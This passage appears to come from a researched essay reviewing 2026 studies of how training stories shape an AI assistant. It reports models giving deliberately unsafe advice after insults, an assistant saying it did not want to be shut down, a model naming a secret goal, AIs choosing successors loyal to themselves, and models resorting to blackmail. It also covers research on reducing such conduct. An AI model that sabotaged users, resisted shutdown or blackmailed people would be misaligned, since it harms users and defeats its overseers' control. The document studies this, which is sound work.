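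Someone insults the helper in only 100 of the 6,000 stories (1.7%), and the helper turns harmful in all of them. The model therefore learned the majority response to an insult, so the small share of these stories doesn't count against Riedl's reply that whatever is common will dominate what a machine learns. A better test of that reply would add, say, 1,000 stories in which a helper puts up with an insult and keeps giving good advice.

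Some of the 16% may not be sabotage. A model may abandon its own good advice after an insult because it treats the insult as disagreement, and Kimi did this even without any harmful stories. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test in which the user made an insult unrelated to the advice, then asked the Assistant to choose between two options, one of them unsafe because of something the user had mentioned earlier. GPT-4.1 trained on 100 harmful stories almost never recommended the unsafe option. After 2,000, it did so between 8.4% and 64.4% of the time, depending on the scenario. Kimi was more susceptible, with rates of 3.2% to 21.5% after only 100. The 100 stories clearly changed GPT-4.1's behaviour in the first test, but they may have done so partly by making it more willing to give in.

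### Preferences that nobody states

In another set of stories, a character gives good advice about spreadsheets but tenses up while doing so, and seems much more at ease comforting someone who has lost a job. The character never states a preference, and the researchers discarded any story if either of two other models found a preference stated outright in the narration. They trained Kimi on either 4,000 of these stories or 4,000 with the preferences reversed, then asked it which of two tasks it would rather do.

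Kimi chose the spreadsheet task over the emotional one 66% of the time after stories about people who seemed to like spreadsheets, 43% after neutral stories, and 16% after stories about people who seemed to dislike spreadsheets. The preference also spread to tasks that no story mentioned. Kimi chose logic puzzles over tasks such as recommending a comforting romance novel 61% of the time after the stories about liking spreadsheets and 32% after the stories about disliking them. The effect was more lopsided in GPT-4.1, whose rate rose from 24% to 67% after stories about people who liked spreadsheets but fell only to 19% after stories about people who disliked them.

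Quixote could not have learned this, because it matched events, and the main events are the same in both sets of stories. Somebody asks for help with a spreadsheet and gets it. Kimi learned an attitude from the narration and then stated the preference outright, which no character had done. Riedl was right that stories contain information about people's minds that a record of their actions would leave out, so someone who checks only what the characters in a training story say and do could miss what a model will learn from it.

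### Which characters change the Assistant

To compare the influence of different characters, the researchers gave each a different quirk. In 4,000 stories, the helper is friendly and knowledgeable, and in half of these the helper brings up bees after hearing an instruction not to do something. In another 4,000 stories, a dismissive person who clearly wants the conversation to end brings up crows instead. The researchers trained Kimi on all 8,000 stories, told the Assistant not to do something during an ordinary chat, and recorded which animal it brought up. They repeated the experiment with the animals swapped, in case bees were easier to learn.

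The Assistant adopted the helpful character's quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive character's about 10%. The researchers call this the affinity effect, because the Assistant adopts more from characters who resemble it. The gap was smallest, at about 30% against 20%, when the other character was equally polite but was asking for help. Friendly helpers also had more influence than sarcastic helpers, saboteurs who confidently give dangerous advice, and colleagues who work through a problem with the person asking. The picture-book experiments on sharing looked for something similar to the affinity effect in young children, with mixed results.

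Learning values from stories would be more promising if the Assistant took after the characters people approve of. This result fits that idea, since most readers would approve of the friendly helper and disapprove of the dismissive one, but several of the paper's other results count against it.

The researchers also paired the less friendly characters with each other, and the saboteur generally had more influence than the dismissive character. Most people would think worse of someone who gives dangerous advice than of someone who can't be bothered to help, but the saboteur sounds much more like an Assistant. This is the closest the paper comes to testing whether approval or resemblance matters more. The result favored resemblance, although the researchers ran each pairing with only one random seed.

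The Assistant's own manner also affected the result. When the researchers instructed the trained models to be dismissive, the models brought up the dismissive character's animal instead. Nobody's opinion of the characters had changed, so approval can't explain the switch. The models had learned both quirks and produced whichever one belonged to the kind of character they were playing. Another experiment used a helper who was sarcastic, wrote in numbered lists and ended every reply in French. As the researchers added these features to the Assistant's instructions one by one, the Assistant mostly showed more of that character's quirk and less of the ordinary helper's.

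The effect even appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, which had no training as an assistant. The researchers trained it on the stories and then used sample dialogues to make it play either a helpful AI or Fred, an irritable friend who would rather be watching television. The helpful AI absorbed more from the helpful characters, and Fred absorbed more from the dismissive and sarcastic ones. In the other experiments, the training examples showed the Assistant writing the stories at a user's request, so it might have just got used to producing odd remarks about bees. That explanation doesn't apply to DeepSeek, because its training had no Assistant in it.

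*Story Imprinting* explains all this by the model's internal state. In the stories, a particular state, roughly "a helpful person has just been told not to do something", comes before a remark about bees. When a user tells the Assistant not to do something, the model enters a similar state, so a remark about bees becomes more likely in the chat too. The character evidently doesn't have to be an AI for the states to be similar, since stories about AI characters had no significantly greater effect in early trials than stories about humans.

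### Mugs and sweatshirts

A further experiment varied the helper's university, which has no bearing on how well a character behaves. The researchers generated stories with a blank for its name, on a mug or a sweatshirt, for example, and filled it with an elite university, such as Yale or Cambridge, or a less prestigious one, such as Wichita State. When the other person admitted to being confused, helpers from one group mentioned otters and helpers from the other mentioned octopuses. The researchers again swapped the animals between the groups, so that only the universities' names could favour either group. GPT-4.1 showed the elite helpers' quirk in 49.6% of conversations and the other helpers' quirk in 21.7%.

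Moral opinions transferred in a similar way. In these stories, a character argues for prioritising either future generations or people alive today. For open questions, the table gives the share of GPT-4.1's answers that favoured future generations.

| Training stories | Future-focused answers |
|---|---|
| None | 25.2% |
| Elite characters argue for future generations, the others for people alive today | 54.8% |
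| Elite characters argue for people alive today, the others for future generations | 21.1% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% |

The stories as a whole favoured neither side, so the university sweatshirts determined which moral view the model shifted towards. This is worrying for anyone who hopes that a model will absorb the values a collection of stories endorses. But the universities weren't always the biggest influence. When choosing between two charities, GPT-4.1 picked the future-focused one 16.3% of the time before training and 69.2% after training on stories with randomly assigned universities. Training on the debates itself changed its choices much more than the choice of universities did.

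The researchers don't know why elite universities matter. The Assistant may resemble their graduates incidentally, because it is an expert on many technical subjects. It might also defer to prestigious sources, but the researchers cite an earlier study in which a source's credibility had little effect on whether a model came to believe a claim.

### Stories without protagonists

These experiments don't test whether being the protagonist matters. The stories are very short and have no clear plot centred on a character. In the stories about bees and crows, the narration alternates between what each character is aware of, so neither has much more story alignment than the other. The narrators don't approve or disapprove of anyone either. *Story Imprinting* therefore can't separate the effects of a character's prominence, other people's approval and resemblance to the Assistant, and neither can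 the 2026 studies of stories written to teach good conduct.

An experiment to separate the effects of narrative role, moral approval and resemblance to the Assistant would need eight sets of stories, covering every combination of central or minor, approved or condemned, and like or unlike the Assistant. One set might follow a courteous financial adviser who cheats his clients until they expose him. In another, the same adviser would appear in only two scenes of another character's story, and in a third he would be honest and his clients would thank him. Each adviser would have a harmless quirk, such as quoting proverbs, and the researchers would count how often the Assistant did the same after training. They would also have to keep the number of words about him constant, so that they didn't confuse the effect of his prominence with the effect of more training text about him. If only resemblance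 matters, the Assistant would pick up the quirk as readily from the dishonest adviser as from the honest one.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to ordinary training, in which stories are mixed with a vast amount of other text. Some simple quirks still appeared when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary chat transcripts. But in the base model, the effect was much weaker when the mixture resembled normal pretraining text. These results are not enough to conclude that *Lolita* has given any chatbot one of Humbert's traits.

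### The Assistant as one character among many

Researchers had some evidence before 2026 that human characters influence the Assistant. *Story Imprinting* recounts that Grosse and colleagues used influence functions in 2023 to estimate which training documents had most affected particular outputs. In one output the Assistant said that it didn't want to be shut down, and one of the most influential documents was about a person struggling to survive in the desert. Readers would presumably admire that person's determination and want them to live. A sympathetic protagonist can therefore contribute to behaviour that people would disapprove of in a program its owner wants to switch off.

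*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a general theory of how the Assistant gets its traits. During pretraining, a language model learns to simulate all sorts of people and characters. Later training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. Each example of the Assistant's behavior is then evidence about what kind of character it is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious programmer would put a security flaw in 50% of programs, and a competent, well-meaning one in 1%. Training on one flawed program multiplies the odds by 50, so the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises from 1% to about 34%. This kind of update would explain emergent misalignment, where, for example, models trained to write insecure code later express a desire to harm people.

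The theory also implies that context can change what a model learns from the same behavior. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, even a well-meaning programmer might write it, and training on such examples no longer makes the model broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act and not to bully.

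By that reasoning, fiction should be fairly safe. When the Assistant writes a requested story about a helper who gives harmful advice, this is evidence only that it can write stories. Yet the Assistant's behaviour changed in *Story Imprinting*. *Story Imprinting* concludes that its results complicate the theory, partly for this reason and partly because no coherent character from pretraining is likely to bring up bees whenever someone says "don't". A defender of the theory could answer that the stories changed what the model expects of helpful people in general, including the Assistant. This is plausible and fits the result with Fred. But it would mean that selecting a good character isn't enough, because later stories about similar characters can still alter it. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their theory explains the behaviour of AI assistants.

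Marks and colleagues are particularly concerned about fictional AIs. The Assistant is an AI, so on their theory it will draw on characters such as the Terminator and HAL 9000. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a thought about its secret goal, it finished with "making paperclips", a stock example in writing about AI takeover. They therefore recommend adding stories about AIs that behave admirably. Early trials in which AI characters had no clear advantage over human ones suggest that stories about decent, competent humans might work nearly as well, at least for simple traits.

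If models mostly take after characters who resemble the Assistant, villains should have less influence on them. Models also aren't very good at playing villains. In *Too Good to be Bad*, the less moral a character was, the less faithfully models played it, from moral paragons down to villains. Models with strong safety training were especially bad at playing villains, while general chatbot ability was a poor predictor of how well a model played them. These results fit the researchers' prediction that safety training would conflict with playing bad characters.

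A model that plays villains badly may still have learned something from them. The models in *Story Imprinting* showed much more of the dismissive character's quirk when instructed to be dismissive. A character can also be bad in only one respect. The helper who turns harmful after an insult is an exemplary Assistant until then, which may be why the behaviour transferred.

### Stories written to set a good example

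Some developers now produce stories to improve the Assistant's conduct. As with the bank stories that Riedl's group requested, the approval comes from whoever commissions them. What makes such stories effective is much less clear.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small language models on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For some models, they added about 1% synthetic text about AIs in high-stakes situations. They then asked the models to choose between two actions in several thousand scenarios. For example, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers or to the AI's own goals. The model trained without this text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Adding text about AIs that chose well cut this to 9%, and adding text about AIs that chose badly raised it to 51%. On questions without matching synthetic text,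 the good examples still cut the rate from 40% to 6%, while the bad ones had no effect.

The model trained on the good examples kept much of its advantage after all the models received the same further training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

Long stories reduced bad choices much less than the synthetic documents did. Tice and colleagues tried two sets. One was out-of-copyright fiction rewritten to include good AIs, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The other was nearly 29,000 stories in which an entity, identified only by a special marker, acts on principles of good character. In both sets, the good character is often not the main one.

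The stories differed from the documents in several other ways, so this result doesn't establish that models learn best from protagonists. The documents were short and dense, and they described the kinds of situation that appeared in the test. The stories covered a much broader range of situations and spent many words on setting and plot. The quantity of text doesn't explain the difference in results, since the rewritten fiction ran to about 880 million tokens and the documents that Tice and colleagues used at the same stage of training ran to about 500 million. The use of fiction alone doesn't explain it either, because the documents included science fiction passages and film plots.

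Being the main character could still matter, simply because more of a novel's words concern its protagonist. A model gets more practice at predicting Huck than at predicting a companion who speaks a few times in each chapter. The affinity effect suggests that the AI companion would influence the model more than Huck would, but if the companion hardly appears, the model has little to learn from.

The stories about the marked entity seemed to help when the researchers told the model that it was that entity, since it then made fewer bad choices than the ordinary model. But they had also removed most discussion of AI from its training text, and in their main experiment that step alone lowered the rate of bad choices from 45% to 31%. The stories may therefore account for only part of the improvement.

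Anthropic had more success with stories. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in scenarios like the 2025 experiment in which most models resorted to blackmail. They think Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This supports the idea that the model was playing a part, though it still misbehaved quite often under its own name.

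One experiment, which used transcripts instead of stories, tested whether a model learns more from good behaviour when the reasons for it are explained. Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI could have done something unethical to achieve its goal but didn't. The model's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. With a second set of transcripts, in which the AI made the same choice but more often explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

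Another set put the user in the dilemma and had the AI give thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of it worked as well as 85 million tokens of the best transcripts about AIs in dilemmas. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have.

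Giving reasons for a good act probably helps because many motives could lead to the same act, such as waiting in line at the pharmacy. An explanation rules out most of them, which gives the model a better basis for acting well when the temptation is different.

A story's narration can explain a character's reasons. Kutasov and colleagues generated about 12,000 stories that describe what an AI character thinks and feels, for example as it sets a boundary or copes with criticism. Adding these stories to documents about the constitution reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. With a large collection of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations with users.

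Kutasov and colleagues don't report results for the same stories with the thoughts removed, so the evidence that reasons matter comes from the transcripts. They acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. A simple quirk can transfer without reasons, since the narrators in *Story Imprinting* never explain the bees. Reasons may matter more when the Assistant has to apply a character's values to a situation that no story described.

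Li and colleagues (2026) take a related approach called model spec midtraining. *Story Imprinting* describes it as training models on synthetic documents that discuss the model's specification, which sets out how the model should behave. A model trained this way can learn the principles from direct discussion without having to infer them from a character's conduct.

However, lessons from documents may not last. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small Llama model on about 3,000 documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the document-trained version saw far more relevant text. But its advantage disappeared after both versions were trained further on 5,000 unrelated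 examples.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through later reinforcement learning and that Claude's behaviour continued to improve. But that later training was meant to make Claude less harmful, so it encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents. The unrelated examples in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment did not further train the model to be kind to animals.
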